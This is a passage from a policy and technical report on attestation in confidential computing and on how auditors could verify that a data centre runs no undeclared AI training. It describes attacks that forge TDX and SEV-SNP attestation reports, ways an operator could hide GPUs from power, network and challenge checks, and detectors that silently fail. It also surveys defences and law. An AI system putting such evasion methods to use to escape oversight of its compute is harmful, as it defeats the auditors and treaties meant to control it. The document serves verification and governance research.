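In February 2026, Intel also released updates for a serious flaw in the TDX module that could give a hypervisor extra privileges (Intel, 2026). The flaw affected live migration, which moves a running VM from one server to another. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* describes a review in which Google found five vulnerabilities in TDX, all of which Intel has patched, and 35 other weaknesses.

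### Dependence on the manufacturers' keys

Every attestation report depends on secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors derive their signing keys. These keys depend on the firmware version, but someone who has the secret should be able to calculate the keys for newer versions too. A verifier that requires recent firmware would then still accept a forged report.

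A government could also force manufacturers to help forge attestation evidence. The essay on permissionless TEEs argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep copies of their processors' root keys, and that the US government could demand them in a national security letter, which forbids the recipient from telling anyone. The author calls this speculative. Even with the keys, the government would still need the encrypted data, which it could demand from the cloud operator.

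The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, says that confidential computing isn't designed to withstand attacks by the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. A company that wants to protect its chat service from dishonest administrators can probably accept this risk. The risk matters much more if the party under inspection is a state with influence over a chip maker.

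### When the operator checks a tenant

An operator can trust attestation reports more than tenants can, although the technology was designed for tenants. The tenant in the running example can't attach a device to the operator's servers or replace their firmware, so it can't carry out most of the attacks in the table on the machines it rents.

However, a tenant could carry out TEE.fail on its own server, then use the stolen key to sign false TDX reports and return them from the rented VMs. The operator can detect this by checking the processor identifiers against its inventory, because the stolen key belongs to a processor that isn't in any of the 128 servers.

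Operators that rent out bare-metal servers have to be more careful, because the tenant controls the hypervisor. If the tenant can also replace the firmware, it has the access that Fabricked and Mior require. The operator should keep control of the firmware and check it before each rental.

An attacker can exploit some flaws from inside an ordinary confidential VM. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes one that could let a malicious VM read the TDX module's memory one bit at a time. In August, Intel (2026) released updates for further flaws, including an authentication error that a confidential VM could exploit. An operator that relies on its tenants' reports therefore needs to install these updates promptly to protect itself.

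### When someone else checks the operator

When an auditor, tenant or model owner checks the operator, they are checking the only party with access to the memory modules, hypervisor and firmware.

Suppose the operator and the tenant in the running example cooperate, or are the same company, and secretly use 28 of the 128 servers for training. Server 101's true measurement, 08be…d2, would fail the auditor's check, so its forged report contains the expected value, a41f…7c. The other fields also pass, because the forger can insert the expected firmware version and debug setting, and it signs after receiving the auditor's nonce, which makes the report fresh. The GPU reports can be genuine, because the training program can run on GPUs in confidential mode.

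The auditor can make this harder by requiring reports from 128 different processors. The forger then needs a separate key or device for each of the 28 servers, but getting them takes relatively little time or money. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes, so stealing 28 keys would take about seven hours. The parts for 28 DDRop devices would cost about 4,500 dollars, compared with almost 1.5 million dollars to rent the cluster for a month.

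The 224 GPUs in those servers could perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days if the slow connections between servers let them run at 40% of a B200's peak speed of 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. An auditor who relied only on attestation would count all of these operations as chat.

Power use and network traffic could still reveal the 28 servers, because forged reports don't change either one. But in this scenario the operator owns the meters, so the auditor may not be able to trust the readings.

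Fabricked also threatens an honest tenant that wants to keep its users' questions from the operator. The operator could let the tenant check a genuine report and then use the attack to turn on debug mode. Checking again might not help, because the victim's attestation status stays the same throughout the DDRop version of this attack.

A model owner has the most to lose from a single forgery, because a thief who deceives the key broker once can keep a copy of the weights. A company hiding a training run, by contrast, has to deceive the auditor at every check. The thief may not even need a machine in a data centre. If the broker accepts any genuine Intel processor, it can't distinguish a cloud server from one in somebody's home.

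### What the manufacturers and France's security agency say

Intel and AMD don't consider the physical attacks to be failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a response to the DDR5 attack, repeats that such attacks are outside the scope of the company's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about SEV-SNP and announces no plans for a fix. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies took the same position on DDRop.

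The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a tenant that trusts the operator to guard its building but worries about hackers or a dishonest administrator working remotely. It doesn't help tenants that distrust the operator itself, and Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use server TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, even though the TEEs rely on the operator for physical security. The manufacturers' argument also doesn't cover Fabricked or Mior, which need no physical access.

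ANSSI concludes that confidential computing isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises users who distrust their cloud provider to find one they trust or to use dedicated hardware in a controlled location. It still recommends confidential VMs as an additional layer of defence, because they make some attacks harder. ANSSI published this on 1 October 2025, and the later TEE.fail, Fabricked and DDRop attacks strengthen its case.

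Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, thinks the technology is meant to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to disclose its customers' data. She considers it a bad idea to design for an operator that nobody trusts. This protection may be enough for many tenants, but it gives an auditor little assurance about an operator willing to cheat.

### Defences and whom they help

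**Firmware updates** are the main defence against attacks that need only software. The operator has to install them, so a verifier should require a minimum version. On AMD processors, the verifier can then detect an operator that deliberately keeps vulnerable firmware, as long as the update changes the version number used to derive the signing key and nobody has extracted the secret that key is derived from. For especially sensitive VMs, one of StackWarp's discoverers also recommends defending against that attack by temporarily disabling hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

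**Cryptographic integrity** is an optional TDX mode that detects some changes to encrypted memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the DDRop researchers read another VM's memory and switched on its debug mode only in TDX's default mode, so a tenant that wants to protect its users' prompts should ask for cryptographic integrity. An attacker can forge the measurement of its own VM in either mode, so cryptographic integrity does little to help an auditor looking for undeclared training.

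**Detecting interposers** has become harder. TEE.fail had to slow down the memory, which someone could notice. DDRop runs at full speed, and Battering RAM evades the checks at start-up. An inspector could still open the server and look for an extra board, but would have to trust that nobody adds one afterward.

Physical security makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with servers. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric access control and constant surveillance, and an attacker would probably need several people to get a device in and out unnoticed. Insiders are harder to stop. SecurityWeek lists rogue employees, data centre technicians and law enforcement among the likely users of the Battering RAM attack, along with attackers who tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. The operator's own guards also don't protect customers if the operator is the attacker.

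**Proof of location** is meant to show that a processor is in a known data centre. Intel has published a format for operators to sign statements that they control a particular processor. *TEE Anchor* describes a proof of ownership that serves the same purpose. A key broker could then reject the server in the garage. Chuang and colleagues also suggest a stricter version, in which users keep a list of processors they know to be in secure places and accept no others.

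These statements help model owners and tenants that trust a particular cloud company, but not an auditor who suspects that company, because the company would be signing a statement about itself.

The Proof of Cloud alliance has people verify that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control. It also plans to use a technical method from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which is designed to work even if the hypervisor is malicious. People could realistically visit the 128 servers in the running example, but checking each processor in person would be impractical for a large cloud. A visit would show where the processors were that day, but the operator could install an interposer afterward.

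## Checking that nothing else is running in a data centre

Visits and attestation reports can show where the 128 servers are and which software they started, but not what else is running in the data centre. Each report covers only one confidential VM, so an operator could run another that nobody has asked about. Gloria Z calls this the "gaping hole" in plans to govern AI through attestation.

The GPUs' reports help the auditor rule out undeclared workloads. In the eight-GPU mode of the running example, all the GPUs in a server belong to the same confidential VM, so a second VM on that server would have no GPU to train a model on. In single-GPU mode, an operator could assign seven GPUs to declared VMs and the eighth to an undeclared one. In either mode, the operator could also change a server's software between two checks, or use servers the auditor doesn't know about. To confirm that nothing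 else is running, the auditor has to account for every GPU at all times.

### What 1% of a data centre can do

In Gloria Z's example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, the operator secretly trains a model on 1% of them. The treaty with the strict limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, the 100 hidden GPUs would reach that limit in:

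10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (100 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

| Hidden share | Hidden GPUs | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
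| 1% | 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 5% | 500 | 23 days | 231 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days |

These times assume that the GPUs always run at peak speed. At 40% of peak, the 100 hidden GPUs would need 289 days. Newer chips would more than make up for the lower speed, since 100 B200s at 40% of their 8-bit peak would need only 64 days.

To rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, an auditor would therefore have to account for more than 99% of the data centre's capacity. The most detailed set of proposals, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, addresses much larger violations, which use thousands of AI chips for several months rather than 100 GPUs for four months.

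### The proposed procedure

Most of the research on completeness is designed for treaties under which states that distrust each other inspect each other's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspectors' task into confirming that all use of known data centres is accounted for and confirming that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. The table combines the steps from the published proposals.

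| Step | What it can catch | What it reveals about tenants | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare all chips and jobs | Chips that turn up in the wrong place | How many chips each tenant uses, and for what | Operators keep much of this for billing; nobody has a full chip registry |
| Commit to logs | Records changed after the fact | Nothing until the auditor checks a record | In use for software releases, only proposed for all the jobs in a data centre |
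| Compare with power readings | Busy GPUs with no declared job | When a tenant is busy, and roughly with what | On single GPUs; for whole sites, only in simulation |
| Compare with network traffic | Results leaving the site | Sampled traffic, inside a guarded cluster | Design only |
| Challenge GPUs at random | GPUs busy with other work, or without the declared model in memory | Little, if the auditor already has the model | Laboratory experiments |
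| Rerun sampled jobs | Invented or exaggerated jobs | Prompts and weights of the sampled jobs | In some commercial projects, not across a data centre |
| Search for undeclared sites | Hidden data centres | Usually nothing | Inspections have long precedents in nuclear arms control |

### Declaring the work and adding it up

The operator first lists every AI chip and every job. In Gloria Z's example, a log entry records when a server ran a model, and identifies the model, data and output only by their hashes. If the operator regularly sends the auditor a hash of the whole log, it can't invent a job later to explain why a GPU was busy. A cloud operator doesn't know what its confidential tenants run, so it has to collect these entries from the tenants and pass them on.

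The auditor then adds up the declared jobs and compares the total with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, explains that if the declared and verified jobs use enough of the capacity, too little is left for a prohibited training run. The report rates the feasibility of this compute accounting as medium and estimates that it would take less than a year.

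In the running example, the 1,024 GPUs could perform 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month at peak speed. Suppose the tenant's log adds up to 30% of that, which would be unremarkable for a chat service. The GPUs may have spent the rest of the time waiting for data or for users, but the other 70% amounts to 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than eight times the proposed treaty limit. To tell idle time from undeclared work, the auditor has to know how efficiently the declared service could have run on this hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such estimates among the open research problems. An auditor whose estimate is wrong by 5% of peak capacity could overlook 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a month, enough to reach the limit in under two months.

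An honest operator can also declare too few operations, because chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory and calculate them again later. The MIRI report gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An auditor with an accurate meter would find 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> unexplained operations and couldn't tell from the total whether they were repeated calculations or a second model.

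A dishonest operator would more likely exaggerate its declared work, so that the chat service seems to have used all the GPUs. Rerunning a random sample of jobs, with the methods already described for single services, exposes jobs that never took place and shows how much computing the real ones need. Gloria Z suggests doing the reruns in confidential VMs so the auditor doesn't see the prompts.

### Measuring power without being misled

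An auditor that distrusts the operator needs its own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's software could replay readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs. They expect that a regulator using a probe like theirs would need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

A single meter for the whole site could easily miss the hidden GPUs in Gloria Z's example. They account for about 1% of total GPU power use, and a change in the weather or the number of users could mask a difference of that size.

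A probe on every GPU can detect much smaller workloads. Kimpson tested training that ran as a second process beside declared inference on the same GPU, using whatever capacity the inference left free. The detector recognised all of this training, but the test had only three runs, one for each share of training, and all used a single GPU.

The detector can also fail without anyone noticing. It uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. In one of Kimpson's tests, the first set covered only a GPU that was writing answers, but the second included an idle GPU. The idle GPU looked so unusual that it raised the alarm threshold too high for training to trigger an alarm. The detector then missed all 188 hidden training episodes. Because it also raised no alarms on the declared answers or the idle GPU, it seemed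 to be working perfectly.

Auditors can expose this mistake by running some known training and checking that the detector flags it. Kimpson's faulty detector flagged only 0.17% of such training, while the working one flagged all of it. But a faulty detector can still pass this test. When a little training contaminated the second set of recordings, the detector flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed a run that shared the GPU with inference. Auditors should therefore also test the detector with training that runs alongside the declared service.

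### Recording everything that enters or leaves

A hidden training run is of little use outside the data centre if its results can't leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The device rewrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as freely chosen numbers in its header. It also evens out the timing, which could carry a message too.
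2. It hashes the packet's contents and sends the hash to the auditor through an optical fibre.
3. A passive splitter in the fibre lets the operator see the same light, so the operator can check that only hashes leave.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. The auditor later picks hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a guarded cluster, which checks that a declared job produced it.

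The two sides generate the random numbers in the headers together, so neither can choose them. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, so it depends much less on chip makers. Nobody has built the device yet. Its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The device would normally sit behind the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic. But in the running example, users' connections stay encrypted until they reach the confidential VMs, so the device would receive only ciphertext. The proposal covers this case by hashing the ciphertext and having the operator keep the keys and the readable records. The operator here has neither, so the tenant would have to store its users' conversations for as long as the agreement requires, which a chat service couldn't do if it promises to delete them.

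The tenant could also have to store a lot of data. Chat services often send each token in a separate message with about 200 bytes of packaging. If each of the 128 servers produced 50,000 tokens per second, that would add up to about 3.3 petabytes a month before compression.

According to the proposal, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records if 0.1% of all records were false. Smuggling out a stolen or secretly trained model would require far fewer false records. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is about 0.004% of a month's traffic. If the operator disguised it as chat messages of ordinary size, 3,200 checks would have about a 13% chance of finding one of them, and the auditor would need roughly 71,000 checks for a 95% chance.

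Even if the device worked perfectly, it wouldn't stop a hidden job from running, and somebody could carry the results out on a disk. The proposal therefore assumes that inspectors also watch the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests recording the traffic between the chips inside the data centre as well. That traffic could reveal a hidden job, but nobody has yet worked out how to use it to show that a cluster ran only the declared work.

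### Challenging a GPU to show what it is doing

Auditors could also send GPUs surprise tasks and time the answers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests several such tasks without relying on trusted hardware. In one of them, the auditor sends a random value, and the GPU derives two large tables of numbers from it, multiplies them and returns a result that the auditor can check with little computation. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer, and an ordinary processor would be far too slow to stand in for the GPU. The auditor repeats the task and compares the average time with a limit.

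A slow answer shows that the GPU was busy, but the GPUs in a popular chat service usually are. Another test from Monfared and colleagues checks what is in the GPU's memory by requiring the GPU to hash particular data, such as the declared model's weights, within a short time. The GPU can read its own memory at several terabytes per second, so hashing 140 gigabytes of weights should take well under a second. If the weights were in the server's ordinary memory, the GPU would first have to fetch them, which would take 14 seconds at the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode.

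The test shows that the declared model is in memory, but a B200 has 192 gigabytes, which leaves 52 for something else. To rule out a second model, the auditor could make the GPU fill the remaining space with random data and then hash that as well. The chat service would have to pause, because it needs that space for conversations in progress. Even then, the operator could move a hidden job to the server's ordinary memory during the test and bring it back afterwards. Frequent surprise tests would slow the hidden job down but wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

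An operator could also use an idle GPU to respond to a challenge meant for a busy one of the same type, so the auditor should challenge all GPUs at the same time. In the running example, the software that responds to the challenges would have to run inside the tenant's VMs, which again requires the tenant's cooperation. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of use rather than proofs.

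### Finding undeclared sites

None of these checks helps with a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how infrared images can reveal large undeclared data centres by their heat. This would work poorly for Gloria Z's 100 hidden GPUs, because a hundred B200s need between 100 and 200 kilowatts, which is no more than many commercial buildings use.

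A registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction would give auditors a better starting point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as feasible in the near term because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Auditors could use the registry to identify chips missing from the declared sites, but not to find out where they had gone.

Chips could help by proving their location. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. Location checks can reveal that someone has moved a registered chip to a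 secret site, but they can't find a chip that was never registered. If somebody steals a chip's key, another machine near the server can answer in its place.

Human sources may be easier to use than satellites or chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work, all of which could begin with little preparation. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A hidden data centre with thousands of chips needs builders, electricians and engineers, but a few people could probably divert 13 servers in a building that already has more than a thousand.

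### Chips that keep their own records

A chip that counted all its operations would solve much of the problem, because the count would include every VM, declared or not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which a chip contains about 10,000 small security blocks. Each block tracks an allowance of permitted computing and stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. If the auditor granted only enough for the declared jobs, a hidden job would use up the allowance and interrupt them. In another design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip.

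*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes adding a protected memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. The chip could record in it the kinds of calculation it has performed, which would help the auditor distinguish a second model from repeated calculations.

A single daily total would reveal much less about a tenant's program than the detailed counters that confidential mode turns off. The bigger obstacle is the time needed to develop and deploy new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. Until then, an operator could hide training on older chips that have no counter, so the auditor would still need a registry and inspections.

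### How researchers rated these methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. It concludes that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. The three technical layers could probably be circumvented until much more research is done, but the three that rely on people could provide some assurance soon. The working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, bases these conclusions on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own analysis.

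Two papers by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester use a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms from published research and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. Physical inspections and coarse power monitoring are currently deployable, while chips that count their own operations still require research. The methods a treaty would need most tend to be the least mature.

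In September 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use, partly from the documentation of four large AI and cloud companies. The highest rating means that a major company already sells the underlying technology, not that an auditor could rely on it against a company that cheats.

The ratings depend heavily on the task being rated. The April paper rates power monitoring as currently deployable for detecting large-scale computing, while the September paper rates it as speculative for measuring energy use per request. Attestation from trusted execution environments requires research as a regulatory tool on AI chips, according to the April paper, but the September paper rates it as near-term as a feature of commercial AI services. A policymaker who quotes either paper's rating should also state the task it refers to.

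Ansari's September paper also rates each mechanism against 12 types of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles (developer, deployer, user, and someone who modifies the model). Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, 17 are inadequate and three are partly effective: attestation from trusted execution environments, signed records of an AI agent's actions, and limits on how fast a customer can send requests.

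A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure gives partial credit for near misses, and without that credit kappa falls to 0.53. Ansari warns against drawing strong conclusions from a sample of seven. The second rater checked only the readiness ratings, so the finding about state-level deployers still depends on one researcher's judgement. The finding is plausible, though, because most of the mechanisms need the deployer's cooperation.

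### Can commercial privacy services become governance tools?

Gloria Z thinks private AI services such as WhatsApp's could be the start of a system for verifying AI agreements. An auditor could check the same attestation reports that users' devices check, without seeing anyone's conversations. Companies could add safety filters and logs to the attested software, so that every request has to pass through them. Customers want privacy, which gives the companies a financial reason to fix security flaws and make their software easier to inspect, so governments wouldn't have to persuade them to install a separate, unprofitable system.

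Attestation would help most with checking the jobs a company declares. If every GPU in a data centre had to attest that it was running approved software, this could also help show that nothing else was running, but the check would then depend on the chip makers' keys, which Gloria Z sees as a serious weakness. A company that sells private chat to the public also gains little from protecting its system against a hostile state. Gloria Z hopes that open chip designs will eventually make the hardware easier to check. Accounting for all computing, even in a known data centre, is among the problems that Gloria Z says have no settled solution.

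*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that inspectors don't need tamper-proof chips, because a state couldn't secretly alter thousands of them one by one and would risk leaving evidence. The argument is weaker if the treaty limit is low. An operator hiding 100 GPUs only has to deceive the auditor about 13 servers. The parts for 13 DDRop devices, which forge Intel's reports, would cost about $2,100.

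Commercial attestation is therefore a reasonable starting point for a regulator that mainly wants to catch careless companies. For a treaty between rivals, inspectors would also need measurements that don't depend on the chip makers' keys, and these would have to be very precise. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the data centre in Gloria Z's example, the operator could complete a prohibited training run every 23 days.

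## What the law can ask of a cloud operator

Inspectors would need a treaty, or at least a new law, to bring their own sensors into a data centre. The law in force in late 2026 requires much less of operators. US export rules require them to find out who owns their large customers, and the EU's AI Act places its duties on the companies that develop models. An operator can comply with nearly all of this without reading a tenant's software.

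| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it asks of a cloud operator | Could the operator comply with a tenant in confidential mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal on foreign customers (January 2024) | Never took effect | Identity checks, and reports on some foreign training runs | Identity checks yes, reports only on what it already knows |
| US export rule on remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 | A licence before it gives a lot of capacity to companies from embargoed countries | Yes, but it can't check one of the exceptions |
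| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House of Representatives, not the Senate | Nothing until regulators write detailed rules | Depends on those rules |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Nothing, but it would allow voluntary reports | Yes |
| EU AI Act | In force | No duty to identify tenants or report their training | Yes |

### The US proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. This was the closest the United States came to making operators report on AI training. The identity checks were based on a presidential order Donald Trump issued in January 2021, and the training reports on one Joe Biden issued in October 2023.

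Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but the US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* never took effect.

Confidential mode would have made the training reports largely useless. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article on the constitutional limits of such rules, explains that operators would have had to report only the training they knew about and would not have had to search for it. An operator that couldn't tell whether an encrypted job was training would have had nothing to report, even though it could have supplied the other required information, such as the customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses.

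### US export controls

The most important rule for operators now comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule against such rentals, meaning one that applies while the bureau is still collecting comments. It took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

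National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the new test. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide more than 12 million units of computing capacity to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that share work count as one. If an operator abroad already has the chips and later rents this much capacity to such a company, it too needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

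The unit is *total processing performance*, a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A B200 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as 36,000. It counts the same with 16-bit numbers, because the speed halves when the length doubles. The threshold corresponds to about 750 of the older H100s but only 334 B200s. The 1,024 GPUs in the running example count as almost 37 million, three times the threshold. If the tenant had a Chinese parent company and rented the servers in Malaysia, the operator would need a licence whether the servers ran a chat model or trained a new one.

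An operator can apply this test to a tenant in confidential mode, because the test depends on ownership and capacity. Resale is harder to rule out. The rule covers access through an intermediary, but the operator can see only which network addresses connect to an encrypted system, not who logs in. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. Companies must report their use of this exception, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). An operator can't tell whether an encrypted job is a recommender system, so it would have to rely on the tenant's statement or ask for an attestation report.

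BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve this before shipping. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS had already warned companies against "self-blinding" in 2025. Under the export regulations, a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact may count as knowing it. Confidential mode is an ordinary security feature, so offering it probably isn't self-blinding, but an operator that used it as an excuse not to ask who owns the tenant would be in a much weaker position.

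The rule is open to legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and it supported a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this support seemed to imply that BIS needed a new law. BIS now says that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited these rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks. Some law firms write that the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and others that it applies to those overseas, so an operator with servers in the United States would need to check the rule itself.

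The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, passed the House in January 2026. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that it would let BIS control a foreign person's use of American chips over a network and decide which chips and customers to cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to pass it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also supports it but argues that the Senate's definition of cloud services is too narrow. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* doesn't list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

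Operators may face similar limits from their suppliers. Nvidia has announced that it will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. An operator can also use its customer files to check whether it is within this limit.

### The EU AI Act

Once a model's training exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A company that only rents out GPUs has none of these duties, and the Act doesn't require it to find out whether its tenants have them.

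The Act may still affect an operator's contracts, because a developer must secure the infrastructure its model runs on and needs the operator's help if it rents that infrastructure. Confidential mode makes this easier. An operator that develops its own large models is a developer under the Act and has all the duties listed above.

In the running example, the tenant would need about 63 days at 40% of peak speed to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and would itself then have to notify the Commission. If it didn't, the Commission might have to get the operator's records to find out. Ansari finds that only training counts toward the Act's threshold, so the declared chat service would never reach it, however large it grew.

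### Constitutional limits in the United States

A future law could go further and require operators to look inside their tenants' jobs. Lu, a 2025 graduate of Stanford Law School, argues that in the United States this could violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and the First, which protects free speech. Courts haven't yet decided whether customers can expect privacy for data they store in the cloud, encrypted or not.

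The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so Lu first has to show that an operator could count as a government agent. Courts have mostly addressed this in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google had searched its customers' files on its own initiative and was therefore not an agent. By the same reasoning, an operator that reports training it already knows about is probably not an agent, but one that the law requires to inspect its tenants' data may well be.

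The government could reply that operators have their own reasons to look for misuse. In another case, the court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had a business purpose for its searches. Cloud companies would find it harder to claim such a purpose because, according to Lu, there is no public sign that the largest ones examine the models their tenants train.

Even if the operator acts on its own initiative, officials who follow up without a warrant generally can't search further than the operator did. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials can open files without a warrant when software has flagged them but no employee has opened them. A workload classifier would raise the same question, because it might flag a job from its power use alone, and investigators who then searched the tenant's data would learn far more than the operator knew.

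Lu next argues that tenants can reasonably expect privacy for encrypted data. Some courts have compared encryption to a locked container, which police normally can't open without a warrant. The law professor Orin Kerr objected in 2001 that encrypted text is more like a letter in a foreign language, and that the law had never protected people from someone who translated one. Other scholars reply that anyone can learn a language, but only someone with the key can read encrypted text. Lu also cites later Supreme Court decisions that protected the contents of mobile phones and records of where a phone had been.

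Those decisions concerned individuals' private lives, so they may help some tenants more than others. The medical questions that users type into the chat service in the running example are at least as private as the contents of a phone. A company's secret training run resembles those cases less, although Lu notes that training data often contains confidential information about people's health or finances.

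Usage figures have much less protection. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1979 to dialed telephone numbers, which the telephone company records for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat GPU-hours, payments and usage logs the same way. Encrypted content is different, because the tenant never gives it to the operator in readable form.

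Tenants might also lose protection by agreeing to an operator's terms of service. In 2020, a court found that a Microsoft customer had consented to a search of his cloud storage this way. But an appeals court had ruled in 2010 that emails stay private even if the provider reserves the right to read them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't state in their terms that they will monitor content for the police, so Lu doubts that accepting those terms amounts to consent. An operator that wants to share attestation results or records with an auditor should therefore get explicit permission in the contract.

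The Fourth Amendment also has limits that favour the government. A judge can issue a warrant for one tenant's data, although an operator without the key couldn't decrypt it. And in 1990 the Supreme Court refused to apply the amendment to a search of a foreigner's property abroad. Foreign tenants using servers outside the United States may therefore have no claim, and US export rules mainly target these customers.

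Under the First Amendment, the government can't freely force companies to speak, but it can make them disclose facts that are uncontroversial and easy to supply, such as a tenant's use of 737,280 GPU-hours. Lu expects courts to be stricter about laws that demand judgements, such as whether a tenant's model could help hackers.

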